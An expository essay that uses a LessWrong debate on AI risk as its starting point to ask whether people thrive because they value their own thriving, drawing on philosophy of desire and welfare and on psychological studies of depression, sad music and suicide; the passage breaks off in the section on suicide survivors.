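# Do People Value Their Own Thriving? Mental Illness, Collective Revenge and the Welfare of People under Powerful Organisations

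## The claim that people thrive because they want to, and the case against it

Thriving, wellbeing and welfare all mean a life going well for the person who lives it. Many human lives go well, and the usual explanation is that people want them to. People look for food and company, see doctors, leave dangerous places and turn against governments that make them poorer. On this view, a powerful organisation or machine that did what people wished would mostly do them good. This view matters to research on alignment, the problem of making a powerful agent (an AI system, a company, a state) pursue the goals intended for it, because much of that research starts from human wishes.

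Critics think the usual explanation, that people thrive because they want to, gets the causes wrong. Some people harm themselves, and whole nations have ruined themselves for revenge. States, armies and employers have had their own reasons to keep people fed and healthy, whatever those people wanted. If those reasons mostly explain why people thrive, human wishes are a less reliable guide to human welfare than they seem, and ordinary people are safe only as long as somebody powerful needs them.

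### The exchange on LessWrong

A short version of the criticism appeared in the comments under *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a post by Logan Zoellner on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. Zoellner put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 to 20 per cent and asked readers for a short, evidence-based argument for a higher figure. A commenter writing as tailcalled replied with an argument that drew on a claim about human beings.

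In a separate branch of the thread, Zoellner expected future AI rulers to treat people about as well as present rulers do. Tailcalled asked why, since present rulers have to treat people reasonably well to keep their societies healthy, and it was not obvious what would force an AI to do the same. Zoellner replied that half the people on Earth would gladly kill someone with Zoellner's political and religious beliefs, so survival already depended on a favourable balance of incentives rather than on benevolence. The figure was rhetorical and did not come from a survey. Neither of them, then, thought that the goodwill of strangers keeps people safe, but the exchange left open how much people's care for their own lives does.

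Tailcalled's answer to the post itself, spread over two comments, goes like this:

1. Every powerful intelligence at present, such as a nation-state, consists of people. It can do well only if they do well, so it has to see to things like food, clean air and accurate information.
2. People do not thrive because each of them values thriving. Some do value it, to some extent.
3. Quite a few mentally ill people act in self-destructive ways, and sometimes an entire nation gets caught in "self-destructive vindictiveness". Gaza was the modern example.
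4. Reproduction and war keep such behaviour within limits. Groups that put their own people's thriving first are much better at raising the next generation and at winning.
5. The same pressure produces moralities that lead people to value their own thriving more directly, which leaves some room for deliberate choice.

Zoellner distrusted arguments of this length on principle, because ten claims that are each 75 per cent likely have only about a 5 per cent chance of all being true. The arithmetic is right for independent claims that must all hold, but several of tailcalled's steps could be true even if another failed. States may need healthy people even if everyone also cares about being healthy, and self-destructive people could exist even if no state needed anybody. Each step therefore has to be judged on its own evidence.

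Tailcalled's argument relies most on the examples of mental illness and vindictive nations, but they support it less than tailcalled suggests. If some drivers crashed on purpose, that would not show that the rest stay on the road for some reason other than wanting to. Exceptions can show that the wish to thrive does not guarantee thriving. If that wish is missing or ineffective in some people some of the time, it could fail in more people under worse conditions, and something else may be keeping such failures rare. This seems to be what tailcalled had in mind. Tailcalled complained that Zoellner was assuming people thrive by default unless war or oppression stops them. Tailcalled preferred an "inertial" model, in which certain neuroses can drive people to destroy themselves, and sometimes many of their neighbours, without any outside push.

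Zoellner's main objection was that the opening claim, that organisations made up of people must look after people, was empirically false. Genocide and slavery had been the norm across human history, Zoellner argued, and humanity was now altering its own atmosphere in a deadly way. Tailcalled answered that this confused conflict between groups with an inability to thrive. People have generally favoured themselves, their friends and their families over others, which leads to conflicts that wreck many lives, but a group that slaughters its neighbours may still be looking after its own members. Tailcalled added that earlier environmental damage had produced environmentalist groups, which then noticed the newer problem with the atmosphere.

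The distinction works well enough for the massacre of outsiders, since nobody thinks a state needs the people it is trying to get rid of. Slavery is harder to fit because an owner needs the slave's work, so need alone cannot be enough for good treatment. One could reply that slaves were never the owner's "own people", but the phrase would then start to mean whichever people the powerful already treat well, and no historical evidence could count against the claim.

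Tailcalled also wrote in that reply that there could have been no human history unless people could tell what was happening around them ("orientation"), had the means to respond ("capacity") and cared enough to use them ("care"). Care of this kind is a value, so this concedes that valuing was one of the necessary conditions. The remaining view is milder than "people do not thrive because they value thriving". It is closer to saying that people do value thriving, though unevenly, and that valuing it would not have been enough.

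Another commenter in the thread suggested how wanting to thrive might be enough. Everyone who earns money has some control over the world, because buying food, or anything else, directs society to produce it. Tailcalled thought this was mostly control over oneself. A person can choose what to eat, or eat too much, and a farmer can decide how much to grow, but if one farmer supplies too little, another will make up the difference. Tailcalled also guessed that cheap, partly automated production has helped to raise obesity rates. If so, this is a problem for the usual view, because sellers supplied what people chose and people's health got worse. It is less clear that sellers supplied what people wanted. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for wants inferred from choices, but many people who overeat would say that their choices don't reflect what they want.

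### Three explanations, and how to tell them apart

The thread contains three explanations of why people thrive, and tailcalled sets two of them against the usual one.

The usual explanation for why people thrive is that they value thriving and act on it. This values explanation could fail because people don't value thriving, or because they value it but are bad at getting it. If it is right, lives should improve when people gain money, information and freedom to act, and self-destructive behaviour should shrink when they get treatment or time to think. People should also do well where nobody powerful has any use for them. Retired people are an imperfect test of this last prediction, because they vote, their children care about them, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to draw one later.

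The dependence explanation is that powerful organisations are made of people and need them in working order. If so, how well people are treated should depend on how useful they are. A government should take better care of its population when it needs mass armies or skilled workers, and worse care when it can live off something else or replace its workers cheaply. Within one country, people whose work is hard to replace should do better than the rest, even if both groups want good lives equally. A commenter under *Varieties of Doom*, another LessWrong post, described a historical version of this idea, in which ordinary people became economically and militarily valuable and humanism followed from those incentives. The commenter added that full automation is now reversing them. This history is a sketch without dates or cases, but it does require that people became useful before they gained moral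 regard.

At best, the dependence explanation accounts for people being "in working order", which is a lower standard than thriving. An army needs soldiers who are fed, fit and able to follow instructions, but such soldiers can still be miserable. Evidence that states invest in schools and clean water when they need recruits would support the explanation for health and literacy, but it would not show whether those people's lives went well in other respects.

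According to the selection explanation, groups that neglect their members' thriving lose out over time to groups that don't, either because the other groups have more children or because they win the wars. Testing this would mean comparing many groups over several generations to see whether those that took better care of their members grew and won. Tailcalled gave no figures for this, and it isn't obviously true. A group could in principle have many children and fierce soldiers while most of its members led wretched lives, and this kind of selection would favour it. The historical record is also biased, because the groups that lasted left most of the documents.

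Selection also works only after the harm is done. A nation that destroys itself for revenge may leave fewer descendants to repeat the mistake, but that doesn't help the people living in it at the time. So even if tailcalled is right that war and reproduction limit self-destructive behaviour in the long run, they limit how common it is, without necessarily limiting how bad any one episode gets.

The explanations can all be true at once, and tailcalled more or less says so in the last step. If selection favours groups whose members care about their own lives, then people today care about their lives because of that history, and they thrive because they care. Similarly, people get hungry because ancestors who did not feel hunger left few children, but hunger is still why people eat. The two sides therefore disagree about what would happen if organisations stopped needing people, as they might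 with capable enough AI, and selection stopped favouring groups that care for their members. Those who stress values expect people's wish to thrive to persist and keep them thriving, at least for a good while. Those who stress dependence expect people to be treated worse fairly soon, because they think good treatment never depended on that wish.

### What thriving consists of

None of this can be tested without some idea of what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that. The main theories are these:

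- Hedonism, on which a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering.
- The desire theory of welfare, on which it goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied.
- Objective list theories, on which certain things, such as health, knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

How easily we can say that someone wants what is bad for them depends on the theory of welfare. A list theorist can say it easily, because the list does not depend on what the person wants. A hedonist can say it too, since people often pursue things that make them unhappy. It is much harder to say on the simplest desire theory, which defines doing well as getting what you want. Many desire theorists therefore count only idealised preferences, meaning what a person would want if they were better informed, thought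 more clearly and had time to reflect. On that version, people can be wrong about what is good for them, but only in ways that information and reflection would correct.

### Five readings of a self-destructive act

Self-destructive behaviour is action that predictably makes the person or group that takes it worse off, whatever the motive. The definition leaves the motive open because it is nearly always in dispute. When a person or a nation comes to harm by its own actions, the critic infers that it did not value its own thriving, but there are at least four other ways to interpret the same event.

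Suppose two families in one house share a boiler, and it breaks in October. The father upstairs refuses to pay his half of the repair, the family downstairs cannot afford the whole bill, and everyone spends the winter in the cold. Any of the following could be true of the father.

- He has a mistaken belief. He thinks a couple of electric heaters will keep the flat warm for less money, and by the time he learns otherwise the repair firm is booked until March.
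- He has lost control of what he does. He means to pay, and says so every week, but he drinks in the evenings and the money is gone by the time the bill comes up again.
- He is making a sacrifice for something he values more. The money is for his daughter's course fees, and he has decided that a cold winter is a price worth paying.
- He wants harm for its own sake. The neighbours insulted him two years ago and he wants them to freeze. Or, in a darker version, he thinks he deserves to be cold himself.
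- Someone other than the people harmed made the decision. His children are cold as well, and nobody asked them.

The upstairs flat goes without heating in all five cases, so revealed preference cannot distinguish them. A better test is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes. The man with the mistaken belief would change his behaviour if he were given correct figures for the cost of electric heaters. The man who drinks the money might agree, on a sober morning, to have the bill taken straight from his wages. If a relative paid the course fees, the man making a sacrifice would have no further reason to refuse. All three would welcome a free repair for the whole house. The man with the grudge would turn it down because his neighbours would be warm, but he would accept a free repair for his own flat alone. The man who thinks he deserves the cold would refuse even that.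 The only way to find out what the children want is to ask them.

Of the five, only wanting harm for its own sake directly contradicts the claim that people value thriving. The man who is wrong about heaters and the man who drinks the money both want to be warm. The father who pays the course fees can still value his own comfort while valuing something else more, and he may well be giving it up so that someone else can thrive. The children are cold because of what their father values, so their being cold isn't evidence about their own values.

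The other readings still weaken the values explanation. A population that valued thriving but constantly misjudged how to get it would need something besides its wishes to keep it alive. In tailcalled's terms, mistaken belief is a failure of orientation and loss of control is a failure of capacity, but in both cases people still care about thriving. An organisation or machine meant to serve them could give them better information or help them keep to their own plans, and they would welcome the help. That help would not serve the man with the grudge, because fulfilling his wish means keeping the neighbours cold.

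It also matters whose harm he wants. A vindictive preference is a wish that someone suffer for a wrong, held even when acting on it brings no gain or leaves the person worse off. The man who wants his neighbours to freeze may still value his own warmth and be sacrificing it for revenge. His wish contradicts the broader claim that people value human thriving in general, including their neighbours'. If he instead wants to be cold because he thinks he deserves it, he is a counterexample to the narrower claim that people value their own thriving. Tailcalled's two examples divide roughly this way. The mentally ill person who self-harms may be a counterexample to the narrower claim, while the vindictive nation more naturally fits the broader one. A nation also includes leaders, children and dissenters, so the people who chose revenge may not be the ones who suffered for it.

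Real cases will often have several causes. The father might resent his neighbours, believe the salesman about the heaters, and drink. Motives can also change over a winter, and a refusal that began as thrift can turn into spite after the neighbours shout at him on the stairs. So the useful question is usually how much of the behaviour would remain without the mistaken beliefs, the loss of control and other people's decisions, and whether what remains includes a wish for harm.

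## A person who wants their own life to go badly

A man who thinks he deserves to be cold is a counterexample to the claim that people value their own thriving, if such a man can exist. Philosophers have given two reasons to doubt that he can. One is an old thesis that nobody can want anything without seeing some good in it, which suggests that he really wants something other than his own harm. The other comes from the simplest desire theory of welfare. If doing well means only getting what you want, a wish to do badly can contradict itself.

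### Wanting things because they look good

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody willingly pursues what they believe to be bad. He says people who seem to knowingly choose the worse course have misjudged it, because a nearby pleasure looks bigger than a distant pain. An argument in the *Meno* is closer to the case of the man upstairs. Socrates gets Meno to agree that bad things make their owner miserable and that nobody wants to be miserable, so anyone who pursues bad things must have mistaken them for good ones. If Socrates is right, all self-destructive behaviour comes from mistaken belief, and better information would cure it.

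Thomas Aquinas held that the will always aims at something that appears good, whether or not it is good. Philosophers now call this view "the guise of the good", and *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* (Kirwin, 2023) traces it from Plato through Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant. *Guise of the Good* (Tenenbaum, 2013) explains that the view allows people to want things they don't think morally good. A thief who sees nothing moral in stealing can still see some good in the money.

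Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) helped to revive the idea that people want only what seems good to them in some way. She imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, replies that he just wants it. Anscombe thought we could not make sense of him unless the mud seemed desirable to him in some respect. She may not have meant this to cover everything people do. *The Undesirable & the Adesirable* (Yao, 2019) points out that *Intention* also allows for people who doodle for no reason.

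### Stocker, Velleman and the underground man

Michael Stocker, in "Desiring the Bad" (1979), called the thesis "clearly and simply false". He argued mostly by describing people. Someone in a foul or desperate mood may want to destroy something valuable, and may choose it because destroying it seems bad to him. Stocker also described the reverse case of people, some of them depressed, who judge that something is good but have no desire for it.

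In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) tries to explain why such people are possible by comparing desire with belief. To believe something is to accept it as true with the aim of getting the truth right. That is why nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", although anyone can suppose it for the sake of argument. If desire aimed at the good as belief aims at the truth, nobody could want something they saw as bad. Velleman thinks desire aims only at what is attainable. A person can wish for the impossible but cannot, strictly, want it, while nothing similar seems to stop them wanting what they consider worthless. He offers this as a hypothesis, though a more plausible one than the view that desire aims at the good.

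Velleman's main example is a man in despair who stays at home with the shades drawn and smashes crockery. He has a reason to do it, because it makes sense to him given his despair. He isn't trying to feel better, which seems as absurd to him as everything else. If smashing things struck him as a good thing to do, even for someone in his condition, he would deliberately not do it. Alex Gregory describes a related view, the "guise of reasons", on which people want to do only what they believe they have reason to do, and suggests that Velleman holds something like it.

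The narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864) is a retired civil servant in St Petersburg who has a bad liver and refuses to see a doctor out of spite. He is arguing with people who think everyone would behave sensibly once science had shown them what was in their interest. He says that if human beings were given a complete table of what is good for them, they would do something harmful on purpose, or even go mad on purpose, to prove that they are not piano keys. Socrates treats good advice as the remedy for self-harm, but better advice gives the underground man more to prove by ignoring it.

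### Whether an apparent good can always be found

He is also the easiest of these people for a defender of the thesis to answer, because he says he wants freedom and thinks it is worth more than his liver. Anscombe treated Milton's Satan in much the same way. She argued that we can understand him when he says "Evil be thou my Good" if he finds goodness slavish and values the liberty of not submitting. Velleman objected that this Satan is rather sappy, since he still pursues liberty and glory as goods.

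Augustine's theft of some pears is another standard case. He and his friends did not want the pears and fed them to pigs. *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear* recounts that he could find no motive for the theft except that it was wrong. But later in the same book of the *Confessions*, he suggests that he would not have done it alone, and that breaking the rule gave him a false taste of God's freedom. With enough patience, one can usually find some motive besides wrongness or harm. Smashing crockery might bring relief, and a guilty person might see his misery as deserved punishment.

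Sometimes the person sincerely denies that what he wants is good in any way. Tenenbaum discusses a squash player who feels an urge to hit his winning opponent with the racket but doesn't believe that doing so would have any value. Defenders can reply that a desire is more like an appearance than a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines still look unequal after you have measured them and know that they match. Hitting the opponent could likewise still look good to a player who knows that it isn't.

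Since the thesis also allows for things that only appear good, it is hard to think of any action it would rule out. Tenenbaum describes a dilemma that critics have drawn from this. If "good" means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, the thesis is false, because people plainly aim at other things too. If "good" means whatever people aim at, which is close to how Hobbes used the word, the thesis is true by definition and we learn nothing about people from it. Tenenbaum thinks there is a third option, since even a very general notion of the good can limit what counts as acting rationally.

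Yao doubts that a purely formal thesis can explain why the man with the mud makes no sense, which is what its defenders use it for. To explain that, the thesis has to exclude some objects of desire, and once it does, cases like Stocker's count as evidence again. Yao would instead say that a desire makes sense when its object is something human beings find "naturally attractive", even if it doesn't look good to them in any way. That would presumably include destroying things in a black mood but not wanting mud for no reason.

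Offering the supposed good without the harm would test the defenders' reply, at least in some cases. If the crockery smasher wants relief, he should be willing to get it in a less harmful way. Velleman's man would refuse every form of relief offered, so relief is a poor explanation of what he does. The test fails for a person who thinks he deserves to suffer, because he can't get what he wants without suffering. It also fails for the underground man, if only an act against his own interest will convince him that he is free. Defenders may well be right that both men see some good in what they do, but saying so doesn't change any prediction about how they will behave.

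The dispute also matters less than it seems to for the question of whether people value their own thriving. The modern thesis requires only that what a person wants should look good in some way, not that it should look good *for that person*. The guilty man may want his own misery because he sees justice in it. Ruling him out would require a claim as strong as the one in the *Meno* that nobody wants to be miserable, and the guise of the good is a weaker claim than that.

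### The paradox for desire theories

Suppose, then, that such a person can exist. A hedonist can work out how well that person's life is going by adding up his pleasures and subtracting his pains. *A paradox for some theories of welfare* (Bradley 2007) shows that on the simplest desire theory, there may be no answer. Fred Feldman seems to have been the first to raise the problem in print, in 2004.

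The theory counts only what a person wants for its own sake. Someone who wants the stereo on just to hear the music gains from the music and gets no extra credit for the stereo. Let the man's welfare *W* at some moment be the total strength of his satisfied desires minus the total strength of his frustrated ones. Put one desire aside, and let all the others come to *a*. The remaining one is a desire, of strength *d*, that *W* be below zero. Then there are two possibilities:

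- The wish comes true, and *W* = *a* + *d*.
- The wish does not come true, and *W* = *a* − *d*.

Let *a* be 2 and *d* be 5. If the wish comes true, *W* is 7, which is not below zero, so the wish has not come true. If the wish does not come true, *W* is −3, which is below zero, so it has come true.

Other values of *a* cause no trouble, as these examples with *d* = 5 show:

| Other desires (*a*) | *W* if the wish comes true | *W* if it does not | Result |
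|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −3 | −13 | The wish comes true and he is badly off, at −3 |
| 2 | 7 | −3 | Neither answer is consistent |
| 9 | 14 | 4 | The wish fails and he is well off, at 4 |

The wish can come true without contradiction only if *a* + *d* is below zero, which means *a* is less than −*d*. It can fail without contradiction only if *a* − *d* is zero or more, which means *a* is at least *d*. Any value of *a* from −*d* up to but not including *d* therefore produces a contradiction. This range is 2*d* wide, so it includes more lives the more strongly a person wants to be badly off. In Bradley's own example, *a* is −5 and *d* is 10, so welfare would be 5 if the wish to be badly off came true and −15 if it failed, and both results are contradictory.

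Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, attributes the trouble to a kind of negative feedback. Getting his wish raises the man's welfare, and the higher welfare then prevents the wish from being fulfilled. A desire to be well off has the opposite problem. If the man in the middle row wanted *W* to be above zero instead, 7 and −3 would both be consistent, and the theory would give no way to choose between them.

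The contradiction can arise even when nobody hates themselves. Skow describes two people, each with a single desire. A wants B to be well off, and B wants A to be badly off. If B is well off, A has what A wants and is well off too. That frustrates B's desire, so B is badly off. If B is badly off, A's desire is frustrated and A is badly off. That is what B wanted, so B is well off.

Some rival theories can have the same problem, including objective list theories that count knowledge or achievement. Bradley points out that if true beliefs make a life better, then someone near the borderline who believes that his life is going badly has a belief that is true only if it is false, because being right would improve his life enough that it no longer went badly. If achievement counts, a person could make a project of ruining his own life, and succeeding would improve it. Simple hedonism avoids the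 problem because it counts a pleasure in full whatever the pleasure is about.

### What it costs to escape

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends the simple theory with the case of a man who feels so guilty about past crimes that he looks for an arduous, boring, insignificant job and becomes miserable in it. His days are full of frustrated desires, since being bored means wanting to be doing something else. His only satisfied desire is to be badly off. The frustrations outweigh that satisfaction, as in the top row of the table, so the theory correctly counts him as badly off.

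Heathwood compares the guilty man's wish to ordinary desires that turn out badly. A thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river gets something good in itself, but the illness that follows does him more harm than the drink did him good. The guilty man also loses more than he gains, but in his case this is necessary, because his wish can come true only if his frustrations outweigh it.

Heathwood answers that the case in the middle row isn't a special problem for desire theories. Someone could want his frustrated desires to outweigh his satisfied ones, and this leads to the same contradiction whatever welfare consists of. Perhaps nobody can really have such a desire, and whatever solves that puzzle will also solve the one about welfare.

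Bradley is not persuaded, because although it may be impossible to want most of one's desires frustrated, wanting one's life to go badly seems coherent unless one already accepts a desire theory. Heathwood's defence therefore commits desire theorists to saying that an ordinary-looking wish is impossible, at least for people whose lives are near the borderline.

Skow shows how odd this gets with the example of a man who has a desire of strength 10 to be badly off and a desire of strength 20 for peanuts, and who is eating peanuts because he couldn't resist them. His welfare is 10 and there is no contradiction. But as he eats, his desire for peanuts weakens, and when it drops below 10, his desire to be badly off has to vanish or turn into some other desire, even though the only change he notices is that he wants peanuts less.

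One could avoid this by denying that anybody ever wants to be badly off. But Skow also imagines a self-loathing man in a bar who says that he has no idea which theory of welfare is correct, but that he wants his welfare to be negative, and not as a punishment. Skow thinks it is somewhat strained to deny that the man wants this.

Skow's own solution is to let desires be satisfied by degrees, from 1 for fully satisfied down to −1 for fully frustrated. Suppose that welfare at any moment can run from −*M* to *M*. The wish to be badly off is then fully satisfied at −*M*, fully frustrated at *M*, and in the simplest version changes evenly in between, so that its degree of satisfaction is −*W*/*M*. Putting this into the sum gives

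*W* = *a* + *d* × (−*W*/*M*), and therefore *W* = *aM*/(*M* + *d*).

With *a* = 2, *d* = 5 and *M* = 20, welfare is 1.6 and the wish is very slightly frustrated, to degree −0.08, so there is no longer a contradiction. The straight line is only for convenience, because the two sides of the equation will be equal at some level of welfare as long as satisfaction falls smoothly while welfare rises.

Skow's solution requires that nobody can have an all-or-nothing wish to be badly off, one that is fully satisfied whenever the person's welfare is below zero and not satisfied at all when it is above zero. Skow doubts that people can tell by introspection that their wish is of this kind. Skow also has no general account of partial satisfaction. For instance, he has no general way to say how far a runner who wanted to finish a marathon in three hours gets what he wanted by finishing in 3:01.

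People may be more bothered by another consequence of the straight-line version, which is that a wish to be badly off always moves welfare towards zero and never past it. With Skow's figures of −6 and 10, and *M* again at 20, welfare is −4. So a miserable man who starts to hate himself becomes slightly better off if nothing else in his life changes. Heathwood's version has a similar result, because it treats getting what one wishes for as good in itself.

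### Restricting which desires count

It is hard to justify a rule that stops the wish to be badly off from counting towards welfare, though such a rule would make things simpler. Bradley considers excluding desires that are irrational or unworthy. He tests this on Jeff, who has done some very bad things, has a strong but intermittent sense of justice, and on reflection wants his own life to go badly. We might think better of Jeff for wanting this, and it may even be what he ought to want, so this rule may not exclude his desire. Saying that Jeff wants to suffer only for the sake of justice doesn't help either, because his misery would then satisfy his desire for justice and raise his welfare, which brings back the contradiction.

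A rule against counting desires about one's own desires would exclude too much, since a smoker who wants to be rid of the craving surely gains something when it goes. A rule against counting desires about one's whole life would still allow a paradox, as Bradley shows with a life two days long. On Tuesday the person's only desire is that Wednesday not go well, and on Wednesday it is that Tuesday went well. If Tuesday's desire is satisfied, Tuesday goes well. That satisfies Wednesday's desire, so Wednesday goes well too, which frustrates Tuesday's desire. If Tuesday's desire is instead frustrated, the same reasoning shows that it is satisfied.

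Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, suggests what looks like a more promising approach, which is to distinguish desires by whose sake they are for. A parent can want a child to win a prize for the child's sake or for the parent's own. If only the things people want for their own sake add to their welfare, Jeff's wish to suffer doesn't count towards his. His welfare is then *a*, whether or not his wish comes true. But it is hard to explain what it means to want something for a person's sake. If it means wanting it because it would be good for them, the theory defines welfare in terms of itself.

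Idealised preferences also seem to avoid the paradox, as Skow notes, because a person who was thinking clearly might no longer want to be badly off. (Skow still prefers the theory based on actual desires and finds the usual arguments against it weak.) But this solution depends on reflection removing the wish. It works for someone whose self-hatred is based on confusion or a false belief, but may not work for Jeff, who came to his wish by reflecting. Proposals to align AI with idealised preferences also depend on reflection removing such wishes.

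This limits what a critic of the values explanation can say. On the unrestricted desire theory, a particular desire can be bad for the person who has it, as the polluted river shows. But what a person wants on balance, with each desire weighted by its strength, cannot be bad for them, because the theory equates welfare with getting it. If the man upstairs wants to be cold more strongly than he wants everything the cold deprives him of, he is doing well in the cold on this theory. A critic who thinks he isn't must rely on hedonism, a list of goods that avoids the problem with knowledge and achievement, or idealised desires. A critic who chooses idealised desires must also show that the man would stop wanting to be cold once he had reflected.

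## Depression and suicide: what people want while ill and afterwards

If some people want their own lives to go badly, we might expect to find them among people with depression. In major depression a person has a low mood or loses interest in almost everything for at least two weeks, usually along with poor sleep, tiredness and a sense of worthlessness. Some depressed people turn down things that might cheer them up, and some try to kill themselves. Tailcalled gave the example of self-destructive mentally ill people without naming an illness, but the example supports the argument only if they act this way because they don't value their own thriving.

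Psychologists have tested what depressed people want by giving them a choice between pleasant and unpleasant things. Other researchers have traced what happened to people who survived a suicide attempt, which gives some idea of how long the wish to die lasts.

### Choosing to feel sad

*Sad as a Matter of Choice?* (Millgram, Joormann and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments on whether depressed people steer themselves towards sadness. In the first, 31 depressed students and 30 others, all women, saw ten sad, ten happy and ten neutral pictures for two seconds each. After each picture they could press one key to see it again or another to see a black screen. On average, the depressed students chose to see 5.4 of the ten sad pictures again, and the others chose 3.6. Both groups chose to see nearly all the happy ones again.

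The second experiment used music to test which moods students would choose. They heard half a minute of each of six pieces and picked one to hear in full. Sixty-two per cent of the depressed students chose a sad piece, such as Samuel Barber's *Adagio for Strings*, compared with 24 per cent of the rest.

In the third study, the researchers taught 61 students to strengthen or weaken their reaction to a picture by thinking differently about the picture, then let them choose which to do. Depressed students chose to strengthen their reaction to sad pictures 58 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for the others. They were about as good as the others at changing their feelings in the direction they chose, so lack of skill doesn't explain the difference. The more often students chose to strengthen their reaction to sad pictures, the more their sadness grew.

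Despite their choices, the depressed students' own answers suggest that they had little wish to be sad, though more than the other students had. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked how much they generally wanted to feel each emotion, on a scale from 1 to 7. Depressed students rated sadness 2.1 and happiness 6.4, while the others rated them 1.4 and 6.8. Someone may also look twice at a sad picture out of curiosity or sympathy.

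### Calm, or what feels true

In *Why Do Depressed People Prefer Sad Music?*, Yoon, Verona and colleagues (2019) repeated the music experiment with 76 female students in Florida and asked them to explain their choices. Of the 38 depressed students, 21 picked a sad piece, compared with 5 of the 38 who were not depressed. Thirteen of those 21 said the music was relaxing, calming or soothing, and only three gave a reason related to negative emotion.

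The depressed students also reported more happiness and less sadness after hearing their chosen piece than at the start of the session. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they first rated their current mood and later rated how the piece made them feel.

In a second task, the students chose between pairs of film-music clips that differed in both emotion and energy. When a low-energy sad clip was paired with an energetic happy one, depressed students chose the sad clip 47 per cent of the time and the other students 14 per cent. When the sad clip was energetic, the groups did not reliably differ. Low energy was clearly part of the attraction but not all of it, because when both clips were low in energy, depressed students still chose the sad one 43 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the others did.

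Arens and Stangier (2020), in *Sad as a Matter of Evidence*, thought that a sample of young women might be misleading. They gave the original music task to 50 outpatients with depression in Frankfurt, men and women with an average age of 41, and to 50 people without depression. About half of the patients chose sad music, compared with about a third of the others. Everyone then rated two reasons for their choice, that the music "made me feel good" and that it "made me feel like myself". Among people who chose sad music, the patients favoured feeling like themselves and the others favoured feeling good.

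The questionnaire did not include calming as a reason, so nobody could give that answer. The two explanations may also overlap. Arens and Stangier suggest that the students in Florida may have found sad music calming because it suited their picture of themselves, although they admit this is speculative.

According to self-verification theory, people look for whatever confirms their view of themselves, even when that view is unflattering, because a familiar self-image makes life more predictable. Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996) tested this in *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*. They told participants that two graduate students were writing personality profiles of them, and that there would be time to read only one. To help them choose, participants saw a short summary of each. One described a well-adjusted, confident, happy person, and the other an unhappy person who lacked confidence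 and was uncomfortable around others. In fact, everyone saw the same two summaries.

Of the 28 depressed people, 82 per cent chose the unflattering profile, as did 64 per cent of the 25 people who had low self-esteem without depression and 25 per cent of the 20 with high self-esteem. People's choices depended largely on which summary they believed. Depressed participants rated the unflattering summary as more accurate, at 7.9 out of 11 against 5.7 for the flattering one, while people with high self-esteem thought the unflattering one was badly wrong. In the low self-esteem group, all eleven who found the unflattering summary more accurate chose it, and eight of the eleven who found the flattering one more accurate chose that.

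People who pick the report they think is true are choosing as most people would choose a medical test. If the harsh report is wrong, they are mistaken, like the man who trusted his electric heaters, and their choice is no evidence that they want to do badly. But belief doesn't explain all of the study's results. Participants also ranked five of their own traits by how much they wanted to hear about each. Of the people with high self-esteem, 58 per cent put their best trait first, compared with 36 per cent of the depressed people. The depressed people still tended to prefer hearing about their better traits, but they were less eager for good news that they would have believed.

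Seeking criticism can also do harm. Giesler and colleagues describe earlier work in which criticism upset people with poor opinions of themselves, who then asked for more. In another study, when students in low spirits wanted criticism from their roommates halfway through a term, the roommates were more likely to have rejected them by the end of it. It is hard to tell from this whether the students foresaw the rejection, let alone wanted it.

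Questionnaire answers in most of this research may also be biased, because depressed people may want to confirm that they are depressed. Hart, Cease and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verifying Depression in Retrospect*, call this theory controversial, and argue that people who are more depressed reconstruct their past in ways that make them seem more depressed. Some of the reported wish for sadness could reflect the same motive.

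### A fairer test of what depressed people want

One way to separate the explanations is to offer people music that is calm but not sad. Mizrahi Lakan, Millgram and Tamir did this with 36 depressed students and 36 others in *Desired Sadness, Happiness, Fear and Calmness in Depression*. Two of the three researchers had worked on the original experiments. The team registered in advance its prediction that depressed people would choose sad music over every other kind.

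The students heard 54 pairs of clips, drawn from music that pilot listeners had found sad, happy, frightening or calm. These are the percentages of pairings in which they chose each kind when it was on offer:

| Kind of music | Depressed students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 72 | 65 |
| Sad | 51 | 38 |
| Happy | 42 | 63 |
| Frightening | 35 | 33 |

The prediction failed, because the depressed students chose calm music most. They chose sad music more often than the other students, and happy music less often. Their direct answers were similar to those in the first experiment. On a seven-point scale, they rated their wish for sadness at 2.0, for happiness at 5.9 and for calm at 6.3. So most of what looked like a wish for sadness seems to be a wish for calm, though studies repeatedly find a small difference in the wish for sadness.

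Choosing music in a laboratory has few consequences, so it matters what people try to feel in ordinary life. In *Prohedonic Emotion Regulation Goals in Everyday Life*, Tuck, Taillon and Thompson (2026) sent surveys to the phones of 179 adults five times a day for two weeks. Participants reported the event that had most changed their feelings since the last survey and what they had wanted to do about those feelings. On average, they wanted to keep up good feelings or reduce bad ones in 82 per cent of surveys.

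People with more symptoms of depression were no less likely to have this aim, but they found it harder to manage their feelings and reported less success. On this evidence, depressed people mostly want the same things as other people but have more trouble achieving them. About 30 per cent of the sample scored above the usual questionnaire cut-off for likely depression, though the researchers did not diagnose anyone.

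Even someone who deliberately spoils a good mood may be trying to avoid pain. In *Dampening of Positive Affect Serves an Emotional Contrast Avoidance Function* (2025), people who tried harder to avoid sudden drops in mood were also more likely to play down their good feelings. That would be a sensible precaution for anyone who expected a drop, although they would lose the good mood. But people who said they sometimes aimed to feel worse also played down good feelings more, and fear of a drop did not account for this. The motive the critic needs may therefore exist, though weakly and alongside others.

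### How long the wish to die lasts

A suicide attempt is much stronger evidence about what someone wants than a choice of music. If people who attempt suicide had a settled wish to die, most of those who survived or were stopped would try again until they died. In *Where Are They Now?* (1978), Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from killing themselves at one public place in California between 1937 and 1971. After an average of more than 26 years, about 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes.

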